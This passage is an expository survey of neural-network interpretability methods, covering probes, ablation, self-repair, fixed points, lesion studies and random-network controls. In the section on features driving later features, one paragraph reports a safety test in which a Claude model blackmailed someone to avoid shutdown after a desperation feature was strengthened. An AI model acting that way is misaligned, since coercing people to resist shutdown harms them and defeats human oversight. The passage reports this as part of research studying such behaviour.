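Gurnee and colleagues changed the activations to test whether the model uses these patterns. Removing the subspace that contains the curve hurt the model's predictions badly only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum prompt, they also subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they changed only six dimensions.

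The researchers also used the mechanism to predict a mistake the model would make. Some of the heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend instead to the characters "@@" in records of code changes, where that pair marks a new starting point. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended partly to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly came from code. Pairs that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to disrupt the prediction more. The researchers call this a visual illusion, though they don't claim that human illusions work the same way. The result is good evidence for their account, since few people would have guessed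 that "@@" matters without knowing about these heads.

The ten features differ from place cells in that a place cell is a physical cell, whereas each feature is a direction picked out by a trained dictionary. Dictionaries of different sizes found features with very similar ranges, which makes it less likely that the features are artifacts of the method, but some features split into versions for wide and narrow lines. The ten features were still essential to the work. The team had first tried probes and interventions alone and made little progress, because they were looking for the wrong quantities.

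### Other models and other quantities

Haiku is a closed model, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on it. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same behaviour in models with public weights. Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% of line breaks correctly, while GPT-2-XL, though larger, predicted only 19.7%, perhaps because GPT-2 was trained on less text with fixed line widths. The more accurate models had smooth curves and features that peak at particular positions. But the count was easiest to read between layers 3 and 18, depending on the model, rather than in the first two layers as in Haiku.

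The reproduction is weaker evidence than the original. It includes no interventions, and it wraps every document at 150 characters. Because the width never varies, a probe that finds the number of characters used has also found the number remaining, so the experiment can't show that these models subtract a count from a width.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (ICML 2026), Bassi and Tomar tested four other ordered quantities: the depth of nested brackets, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. In two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B, they found curves tiled by place-cell-like features when the model could compute the quantity from the token itself. When the model had to combine information from many positions or extract meaning, the representation had more dimensions or no clear order. For indentation, attention heads in Qwen3-4B twisted the curve 4 to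 10 times as strongly as those in the Gemma models.

The distinction between the two kinds of task can't be quite right, because counting the characters in a line also requires combining many positions, and Haiku represents that count on a clean curve. The amount of training on a task may also matter, since line breaks are so common in training text. Models don't necessarily represent ordered quantities on clean curves. Interventions confirmed that the subspaces carried relevant information in every setting Bassi and Tomar tried, including those with messy geometry.

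### When geometry misleads

The curve in Haiku was easy to see because the researchers knew which quantity to average over. Researchers without that knowledge often look at the directions in which activity varies most. This assumes that a feature's share of the variance reflects its importance, which can be badly wrong.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network trained to report two properties of a string of binary digits. The easy property was a linear function of the digits, and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly, and its last step treated them alike. But in the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the main directions of variation showed clear clusters for the easy property and almost no trace of the hard one.

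A small example shows how this affects RSA. Suppose a network represents an easy property as +3 or −3 in one unit and a hard property as +1 or −1 in another, so that the signs give both properties without error. The four possible patterns form six pairs. Patterns that differ only in the easy property are 6 apart, those that differ only in the hard property are 2 apart, and those that differ in both are 6.32 apart. For the same three kinds of pair, the distances are 6, 0 and 6 in a network with only the easy unit, and 0, 2 and 2 in a network with only the hard unit. The full network's distances correlate at 0.998 with those of the easy network and at −0.44 with those of the hard one. Judged by RSA, the full network would seem to have nothing in common with the hard network, although both represent the hard property without error.

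Trained networks behave in much the same way. Networks that had learned both easy and hard tasks looked very similar to those that had learned only the easy ones. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks. Comparisons between models and brains can mislead in the same way.

Part of the cause is that networks tend to learn simple properties first, and whatever they learn first takes up more of the activity. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. Networks can also compute a nonlinear property in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another, so its variance is spread more thinly and differs more between networks.

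Most directions may be noise, which is a reason not to weight them all equally. In the small network above, all but two dimensions were irrelevant to the output. Other similarity measures often share the bias. Interventions are better evidence, but researchers usually use the same biased tools to choose what to intervene on, and a strong intervention on one feature can hide another's contribution. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and then checking which behaviours the known representations explain. If the network outputs two properties and the known features account for only one, the set of known features is incomplete. This works well for a network with two outputs, but no one can list everything a language model does.

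Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case that shows a system can compute with information in a format an observer can't interpret. It is a method for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result looks like gibberish to an observer without the key, yet the calculation is systematic. The method is too slow for many practical uses, so trained networks are unlikely to work this way.

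### Fixed points in recurrent networks

Dynamics matter most in *recurrent* networks, which read their input one step at a time and apply the same weights at every step. The network's state is the list of its units' activations, which can be pictured as a point moving through a space with one dimension per unit. While the input stays constant, the point's movement depends only on its current position.

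A *fixed point* is a state at which the network's activity stops changing. If the network returns there after a small push in any direction, the point is stable and is called an *attractor*. Attractors can serve as memories because the network stays in one after the input ends. A *saddle* is a fixed point that pulls the state in along some directions and pushes it away along others, so it can lie on the boundary between states that lead to one memory and states that lead to another.

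Running a network will find its attractors but not its saddles, because the state moves away from them. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, found a simple way round this. If the state x changes at the rate F(x), they define

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is zero at every fixed point and small wherever the state moves slowly. A computer starts from states the network visits during its task and adjusts x to make q as small as possible. Close to the points it finds, the movement is almost linear, so standard mathematics shows in which directions a small push will grow or shrink.

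Their simplest example has two units, x₁ and x₂, which change at the rates (1 − x₁²)x₂ and x₁/2 − x₂. Both rates are zero at (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). Near (0, 0), a push in one direction grows at a rate of about 0.37 and a push in another shrinks at about 1.37, so this point is a saddle. The other two points are attractors. A state that starts close to the saddle ends up at one or the other, depending on which side it starts on.

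Sussillo and Barak then trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits, each of which a brief pulse could set to +1 or −1. They did not design the mechanism it would use. Using their method, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits, and most of the rest were saddles with a single unstable direction. To test whether the network used the saddles, they gradually increased the size of a pulse. With each increase, the state came closer to a saddle before falling back, until a slightly larger pulse carried it past the saddle and into the next memory.

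The method also works on language, at least for simple tasks. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, studied networks that classify text as positive or negative. They found an approximate line of fixed points, which lets the network keep a running total as it reads. Networks trained on the same task can have very different weights, but *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) cites evidence that their fixed points are arranged in the same way.

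### Motifs shared between tasks

A network trained on many tasks might develop a separate mechanism for each. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks like those psychologists give animals. In one task, the network received a direction and, after a delay, had to respond in that direction. In another, it had to respond in the opposite direction. An extra input specified the current task.

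The networks reused *dynamical motifs*, arrangements of fixed points that each carry out one step of a computation. Tasks that required memory of a direction, for instance, shared a ring of fixed points, with one place on the ring for each direction. The researchers tested for sharing by gradually changing the task input from one task to another. They counted the relevant fixed point as shared if it moved smoothly and remained equally stable. Even networks nearly ten times larger and free of noise shared motifs, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing.

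Motifs also made new tasks easier to learn. The researchers trained a network on two tasks that between them contained the steps of a third, froze its connections, and let it learn only a new task input. It learned the third task about as quickly as a network trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that lacked one of the steps learned much more slowly or failed.

Driscoll and colleagues' test can show sharing between two tasks but can't rule it out, because a fixed point that jumps along one path between the task inputs might still move smoothly along another. Their method also relies on inputs that stay constant within each stage of a task. A continuously changing input, such as a moving target, may produce dynamics that fixed points describe poorly.

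### Why a transformer is a poor fit

A transformer has no repeated update of this kind. Its state passes once through a stack of layers, each with its own weights, so the next layer can still change a state that one layer leaves unchanged. For example, suppose one layer turns a number x into x/2 + 1 and the next turns it into x/2 − 1. The value 2 is a fixed point of the first operation, but the second moves it to 0. The process also ends after a few dozen layers, whether or not the state has settled.

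Some researchers treat a transformer's layers as steps in time. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the residual stream through Llama 3.1 8B, while acknowledging that transformers lack the inherent dynamics of recurrent networks. They plotted the activation of each coordinate against its rate of change across layers and found about 11 rotations on average. Any quantity that rises and falls will trace loops when plotted against its own slope, so this result is less striking than it sounds. In a more interesting experiment, they moved the stream to a different position partway through. After changes in the middle layers, it tended to return towards its usual path, but after changes at the first or last layer, it often ended up far away. A true attractor would not depend on the layer in this way. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports that transformer states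 oscillate from layer to layer instead of flowing smoothly towards attractors, possibly because attention and feed-forward steps alternate.

In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) accept that the rule changes at every layer and use a weaker notion. They ask whether the output stays the same when they suppress attention's contribution from a given layer onwards. Predictions generally changed less when the suppression started later, though this varied from token to token. They conclude that attention gathers context early and that feed-forward blocks mostly refine the result afterwards. That may be right, but starting later also removes fewer attention steps, so one would expect a smaller effect anyway.

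Measuring movement between layers can also miss much of the computation. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) finds that what the model is computing depends on both the location of the state and its displacement from one layer to the next.

State-space models such as Mamba should suit the theory better, since they carry a hidden state from token to token. But each token changes the update rule, so the input is never constant for long. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) uses control theory to measure how strongly each token can influence the hidden state. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that a version of Mamba with more stable dynamics performed better. That version included several changes that the researchers didn't test separately, so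 the improvement may not come from stability.

The best match is a newer kind of language model that reasons by passing its state through the same block of layers many times. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four such models on school maths problems. In three of them, the state after each layer quickly settled to a fixed value. These values differed between layers, so the state repeated the same cycle on every loop. In the fourth model, Ouro, the state kept drifting.

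A simplified version of the update shows why some models settle. Let e stand for the original input, which the model adds again on every loop, and let B be a matrix of weights:

x_next = ρx + Be

If ρ is 0.25, the distance to the fixed point shrinks to a quarter on each loop, and after eight loops it is less than 1/50,000 of its original size. If ρ is 1, the model adds the same amount every time and the state grows without limit. Blayney and colleagues trained small models with different values of ρ on at most 16 loops, then ran them for up to 128. Prediction quality held steady with ρ at 0.25 but got worse beyond 16 loops with ρ at 1.

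Fixed-point theory makes this kind of prediction for recurrent networks, and here it holds in a language model. It is less clear whether settling is good for reasoning, and Blayney and colleagues leave that question open. Once the block reaches its fixed point, it returns the same state every time it runs, so further loops add computing time without changing the answer.

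## Information that is present and information that is used

Researchers often conflate four claims: that they can decode a property from a system's activity, that the system uses the property, that a certain part of the system matters causally, and that this part plays a particular role. In the study of line breaks, a probe could decode the character count from Haiku's activations, but only interventions showed that the model uses the count.

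Suppose a network's hidden state holds two numbers, a and b, and its output is y = a. A probe can decode b from the hidden state without error, but the network doesn't use b, because changing it never changes the output.

Suppose the network also has a third number, g, which is always 1, and its output is y = g × a. Setting g to zero makes every output zero, so g has a causal effect, but it carries no information about the input because it is the same for every input. The number a does carry information that the network uses, but setting a to zero doesn't show how the network uses it, because the output is zero whether the network computes a, 2a or a². To tell these apart, a researcher has to set a to other values, such as 2 and 3, and compare the outputs with what each formula gives.

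Hu and colleagues argue that neuroscientists and AI researchers have run into the same gaps between these claims. They propose five principles for getting from an observation to an explanation, preceded by a "Principle 0" about measurement. Researchers are meant to return to the principles as evidence comes in.

### What to put in place of a missing part

Principle 0 is that every conclusion depends partly on how the researcher measured. For example, it is not obvious what it means to ablate, or remove, part of a network, because the later layers still need a number in its place and the researcher has to choose one.

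*Zero ablation* replaces a part's activation with zero. *Mean ablation* replaces it with the part's average activation over a set of inputs. *Replacement ablation*, usually called resample ablation, uses the part's activation on a different input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds a fourth option, a constant chosen to do the least harm to the model's predictions.

The choice of ablation method can change the result. In the example above, zero ablation of g destroys the output, but mean and replacement ablation both replace its value of 1 with another 1, so the output stays the same. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that these two methods delete only information that varies across the chosen inputs. This is useful for studying one narrow task without disrupting the model's general ability to handle grammar.

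*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect an activation of zero to be neutral for the model. Suppose a unit has an activation of 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones. The neutral value is 5, and zero is five times as far from it as the normal value for "false". Zeroing the unit therefore sends the later layers a signal for "false" far stronger than any real statement produces, which training never prepared them for, rather than removing the signal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes all ablations as doses of a signal whose size the researcher usually hasn't chosen.

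Mean ablation can cause the same problem. If a unit's activation is always +1 or −1, its mean may be 0, a value it never takes. A later unit that squares this activation would then produce 0 instead of the 1 it always produces normally. Replacement ablation avoids this because it uses only values that occur naturally, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls it probably the most principled method for that reason. But it combines one part's response to one input with the other parts' responses to another, a combination that perhaps no single input would produce.

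Researchers also choose whether to ablate a unit, a feature, a circuit or a population. Hu and colleagues' Principle 1 is to treat this choice as a hypothesis. In the language model with readable units, for example, a researcher who ablated only the unit for function words would have missed how much the model relies on the distinction between function words and other words.

### Decodable in more places than it is used

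Principle 2 separates the information that is in a system from the information the system uses. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, tried to separate them in human vision. Fifteen people in a brain scanner looked at 92 pictures of objects while doing an unrelated task. At each point in the scans, the researchers trained a classifier to tell animate objects from inanimate ones from nearby activity. The classifiers succeeded at 11,745 points, throughout the scanned part of the visual system.

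They then compared the classifiers with the reaction times of 50 other people who had sorted the same pictures. If the brain decides using the same information as a classifier, people should find pictures far from the classifier's boundary easy and sort them quickly. For animate objects, distance from the boundary predicted reaction times at only 6,410 points, and for inanimate objects it predicted them at none. Classifiers could distinguish humans from animals at 4,863 points, but distance from the boundary didn't predict reaction times at any of them.

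Grootswagers and colleagues treat this evidence as suggestive. The brain might use the information in the other places for a different task, or read it in a way the classifier doesn't capture. A correlation doesn't prove that the brain uses the information either. Colourful objects, for example, might be both quicker to sort and farther from the boundary. The researchers conclude that only a causal test could show whether the brain uses the information.

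Language models pose the same problem. Hu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues, who found that models encode linguistic properties their training task doesn't require. In the same year, Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depends on that property. They removed a property from the activations and checked whether the model's predictions changed, a causal test that the vision study lacked. This test is harder to run in a real model than in the example with a and b, because features overlap and removing one can damage others.

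### A songbird that recovers

When part of a system is damaged, the rest of it responds, so even a clear causal effect can mislead. Hu and colleagues' Principle 3 is therefore to distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Their example from neuroscience is *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015), a study of zebra finches and rats.

A small area of the finch brain called Nif sends signals to another area, HVC, which controls the timing of the bird's song. Researchers temporarily silenced Nif with a drug in five birds. The birds still sang, typically within 20 minutes, but their songs became disordered and resembled the babbling of young birds. When the researchers permanently destroyed Nif in five other birds, the birds resumed singing two days later and sang much as before. The drug result alone would suggest that Nif helps produce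 the song.

To find out why, the researchers recorded from HVC in four birds right after damaging Nif on one side. Activity in HVC dropped at once, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. Both recovered over the next few days, and much of HVC's activity pattern came back overnight, when the birds weren't singing. HVC apparently needs input from Nif to stay in its working range, but it can adjust to losing that input, and it doesn't need Nif to specify the song.

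Otchy and colleagues found the same discrepancy in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. One rat lost the skill when they silenced part of its motor cortex. They later destroyed its motor cortex, and ten days afterwards the rat performed normally. They call an area *permissive* if a behaviour depends on its activity but not on any information from it, and *instructive* if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour needs. In the earlier example, g is permissive and a is instructive.

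### Attention heads that other parts make up for

Language models compensate much faster. A model's weights don't change during an experiment, so it can't recover over several days, but later layers can offset a missing part within the same run. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this by replacing the output of single attention heads on ordinary text. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2. The rest of the network has made up the other 0.3, an effect researchers call *self-repair*.

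They found self-repair in several families of models, mostly in the later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the network more than made up for the loss, and the model did better without the head.

Silencing Nif in the finch made it look more important than it was, whereas ablating an attention head in a language model tends to make the head look less important than it is. Zero ablation is closer to the finch experiment because it can disrupt later layers that needed only a normal level of input.

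Some self-repair is only an effect of rescaling. Before a model computes its scores, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so what remains is divided by a smaller number and ends up larger. If the correct token has a score of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, removing the head should leave 9.5. But if everything that remains grows by 2%, the score is 9.69, and the head appears to have contributed only 0.31. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

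Other cases come from parts that already counteracted the head before it was removed. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later unit, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7. Without the head, the later unit stops subtracting, so the total falls by only 0.3. The other 0.7 is offset because an opposing signal has stopped, although it looks as if something has repaired the damage.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains self-repair in general. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true, and found one or two units in each that accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then changed the signal in these units step by step, from its normal value to the value for the opposite verdict. Of the 81 downstream directions they tested, 68 changed roughly in a straight line, and 52 of these opposed the main units, so the opposition was already present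 before any ablation. A backup that switches on only after a failure would have stayed inactive at first and then changed abruptly.

This is good evidence against emergency backups in that task, but elsewhere there may be more than one mechanism. The best-known case is GPT-2 small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, the *name movers*, copy the name to the output. Ahmad and colleagues also tested this circuit and found that seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the straight-line pattern. All seven were of the opposing kind, which supports their explanation, but it doesn't account for the other three heads. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two heads that normally suppress the predicted name account for 39% of the self-repair when the name movers are removed, and that the backup heads work differently.

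*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Suppression fell almost to zero, while the contribution of the backup heads grew. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads didn't reproduce that growth, so the backup heads must respond at least partly to indirect effects.

### What later features do with the signal

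Knowing that a feature is active, and what it seems to be about, often isn't enough to tell what it does. In May 2026, Anthropic published preliminary results on features that look alike but have different effects. In one example, a model had to name the colour of grass in a single word. Two of the active features respond to text about green and promote related words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing.

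The researchers found that the two features drive different later features. The one that changed the answer drives features for naming colours in several languages, including one for saying "green". The second drives features for hexadecimal codes, the strings of digits and letters that web pages use for colours. To test this, they asked for the hex value of green while suppressing the second feature, and the model's answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). Hu and colleagues ask for predictions of this kind, which follow from a specific account of what a part does. The result also means that a feature can be unused on one prompt and essential on another.

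To test whether this generalises, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's behaviour on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to identify that feature by ranking the candidates, and varied the information they gave it. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

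| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it drives | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual descriptions, Opus did little better than chance, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen features whose descriptions looked alike. The later features helped only modestly, and ten groups is a small sample.

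The distinction can still matter in safety work. In a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, researchers strengthened several features related to desperation. Only one made the model resort to blackmail, and it was also the only one whose later connections suggested acting on desperation rather than just discussing it.

### Silencing one side, then both

Principle 4 is about how the parts depend on one another, which a single ablation usually can't reveal. Hu and colleagues take their example from *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (Li, Daie and colleagues, 2016). While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in the premotor cortex on both sides of its brain maintain a pattern of activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain the plan by itself, both might hold copies, or each might need the other.

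When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but recovered quickly once the silencing ended. That side could have recovered unaided or with help from a third area, but when the researchers silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the end of the delay. Together, these results suggest that either side can hold the plan and that an intact side can restore the other.

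Permanent damage can reveal redundancy in a similar way. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, describes two areas that can each trigger eye movements in animals. Destroying one causes only a temporary deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same logic to the name movers in GPT-2 small. The model normally scores "Mary" 2.57 points above "John". Removing the three name movers lowered this margin only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing each separately and adding the effects.

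Their method for finding backups measures the damage from removing a head, first with the name movers in place and then without them, and subtracts the first figure from the second. A backup scores high because removing it does much more damage once the name movers are gone. A head scores about zero if it is irrelevant or matters equally in both cases. In a random pair of one known backup and one other head, the method ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, and the method's figure dropped to 40%.

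The method worked less well elsewhere. Across twelve further tests, its scores correlated positively with the measured amount of repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### The same behaviour from different parts

Principle 5 is to look for what stays the same when conditions or components change, and to reconsider the level of explanation accordingly. Hu and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, led by Curt Tigges and Jack Merullo, which found that the algorithms in language models' circuits stay fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, even when different heads carry them out. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports a similar result in finches. After inhibitory neurons in HVC were permanently blocked, the birds recovered their song, although the activity in HVC returned only partly to its earlier pattern.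 In both cases, an explanation tied to particular heads or firing patterns would have failed even though the behaviour survived.

### Better experiments, same compensation

These standards of evidence carry over well from neuroscience to AI because they concern what follows from an experiment, whatever the system is made of. They are also easier to meet in a model. Otchy and colleagues had to use a simulation to argue that HVC recovers by adjusting its own excitability. In a language model, researchers can run the same input with and without a part and hold everything else fixed, which nobody can do in a living brain. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues forced the backup heads to produce the outputs they had given in the intact model. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so the backups were responsible for some of the repair. Gong and colleagues also held the model's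 rescaling step at its normal values, which raised the method's success at ranking backups from 94% to 98%.

Exact intervention makes compensation easier to measure but doesn't prevent it. A researcher who doesn't already know which parts back each other up may have to remove them in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but these form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting from a known set of primary heads. In a less well-studied circuit, the primary heads may be unknown, and single ablations can miss them because their backups compensate.

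## Checking the methods on cases where the answer is known

A researcher who ablates attention heads in GPT-2 has no known answer to check the result against, so if the method misses a backup head, the result won't reveal the mistake. One way to judge how far to trust a method is to try it on a system that people already understand. The method should find a known mechanism if the system contains one, and nothing if the system has no relevant mechanism. Neuroscientists ran the first test on a computer chip and the second on a dead fish, and their standard methods did badly on both. AI researchers have since begun to test their own methods in the same way.

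### A processor playing Donkey Kong

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502 chip as if it were an animal. The chip was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a near-identical version ran the Atari game console. An earlier team had photographed it under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate it. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation and treated each game as a behaviour. They could record every transistor at every moment.

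Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers held in two registers (small stores for single numbers). The adder is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors. A good method should recover at least part of this hierarchy.

For the lesion study, the researchers forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. When damaged, 1,560 of the transistors each stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. The rest had no effect. No part of the chip is specialised for Donkey Kong, so it would be wrong to call one of the 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor". These transistors carry out simple functions such as addition, and presumably one game needed an operation while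 starting up that the other two did not.

Neuroscientists also draw *tuning curves*, which plot a cell's firing against some property of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, yet none of the five shown in the paper is directly involved in setting it. The tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game. If a bright title screen comes before a dark first level, for instance, any transistor that switches on more often during the title screen will appear tuned to bright pixels.

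Measures of connectivity were only partly accurate. An algorithm that grouped transistors by their wiring found several types, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Some of the groups matched real roles, such as storing a value. *Granger causality*, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict the future of another, correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds results. But it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Someone without the chip's diagram couldn't have told which links were real.

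The researchers also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. The clock and the read-write signal are real and important, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the processor computes anything.

Most of these results are accurate as measurements. For example, Donkey Kong does fail without certain transistors. But the methods relate activity to a game, to the screen or to other activity, and none of them describes an operation such as adding two numbers. More data would not have helped, because the researchers already had complete data.

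### Is the chip a fair test?

One objection is that brains differ from processors, and Jonas and Kording agree that the differences are large. Neurons have far more inputs than transistors and work in parallel on a much greater scale, and the brain evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. They reply that nobody has given a reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. They are right that anyone who expects this should have to justify it, but their reply isn't evidence that the methods fail on brains or on trained networks.

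The chip's behavior during a game depends largely on the game's program, which is stored outside the chip and which the researchers did not damage. A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, so an ablation is more likely to affect the ability itself. This is a difference of degree, since a prompt also acts somewhat like a program.

Another objection is that the analyses began without a hypothesis. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known that the chip contains them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) concludes that the study needed a theory of which structures do which jobs, not more data. Suppose, for example, that a researcher suspects the chip adds binary numbers and carries as people do on paper. In binary, 1 + 2 is 01 + 10, which needs no carry, while 1 + 1 is 01 + 01, which does. Disabling the carry should therefore leave 1 + 2 equal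 to 3 but turn 1 + 1 into 0. A wrong theory would be unlikely to predict both results.

That experiment requires control over what the chip is calculating, and Jonas and Kording had only whole games to work with. People who study language models have more of this control because they write the prompts. The chip study is a serious warning to anyone who ablates units and watches the score on a broad test. It has less force against work such as the study of line breaks in Haiku, where the researchers used their account of the mechanism to predict a mistake.

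### A dead salmon and 8,064 tests

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner measures a signal related to blood oxygen in small blocks of space called voxels. In 16 of 8,064 voxels, the signal was significantly higher while a photograph was on the screen than during rest. Several of these voxels were clustered inside the salmon's brain cavity.

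The researchers had used a common threshold, p < 0.001, which a voxel with no real response will pass about once in 1,000 tests. With 8,064 voxels, about eight should pass by chance. If the voxels were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴, or 99.97%. Sixteen is not very surprising either, because neighbouring voxels share much of their noise and tend to pass together.

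This is the problem of *multiple comparisons*, and it has standard remedies. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of at least one false positive at 5%, each voxel would have to pass a threshold of 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006. This is too strict for brain scans, where neighbouring voxels are far from independent, so researchers use versions that account for the dependence. A more lenient approach limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. Bennett and colleagues tried one correction of each kind, and no voxel in the salmon passed either, even when they relaxed the limits to 25%.

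Many researchers made no such correction. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues report that 193 of 260 relevant papers in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had corrected for multiple comparisons, but only 9 of 42 presenters at one conference session had. Some researchers instead ignored any cluster below a minimum size. But simulations had shown that a significance threshold of 0.005 with a minimum of ten voxels produces a "significant" cluster in pure noise almost every time. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how people think about corrections in brain imaging.

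The same arithmetic applies to language models. Anyone who uses the salmon study's threshold to test all 36,864 feed-forward units of Pythia-160M for a link with some concept should expect about 37 false positives.

### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

The closest AI counterpart of the salmon is a network with random weights. It has the same layout as a trained model but has learned nothing, so any explanation of how it performs a task must be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that many standard methods produce explanations anyway. *Attribution* methods, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove the output, can produce plausible pictures for a model with scrambled weights. Probes can read linguistic properties from random networks, and sparse autoencoders find features in them that look interpretable. Researchers have even used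 causal methods to find circuits in random networks and to match the networks' internal states to algorithms.

In one demonstration, the researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomly initialised copy of BERT, a language model from 2018. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove these correlations, as it did for the salmon. But a probe trained on the activations also classified the reviews better than chance, and the correction would not remove that result. A random network still gives "superb" and "dreadful" different activations, so a probe with enough labelled examples can learn which words go with praise even though the network has learned nothing.

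The solution is to compare the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. A researcher runs the same analysis on B random copies and counts the number b that do at least as well as the trained network. The estimated p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(B + 1)

If none of 20 random copies does as well, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test is therefore practical even for fairly large models, particularly since shuffling the labels or randomising a single block of the network can also serve as a control.

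The researchers applied this test to three well-known kinds of result, with 100 random copies for each. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of reviews far better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The third was an earlier finding that a probe can read a place's latitude and longitude from a model's activations after the place's name. In Pythia-160M, a probe could already do this moderately well (R² of about 0.45) from the learned table that converts tokens to numbers. When the researchers kept that table but randomised the rest of the model, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than that, so the finding passed the test, but the layers had added much less than a comparison with guessing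 would suggest.

The control measures only what training added to the information already available from the words. BERT may well use the information from the words too, so the result does not show that it ignores sentiment.

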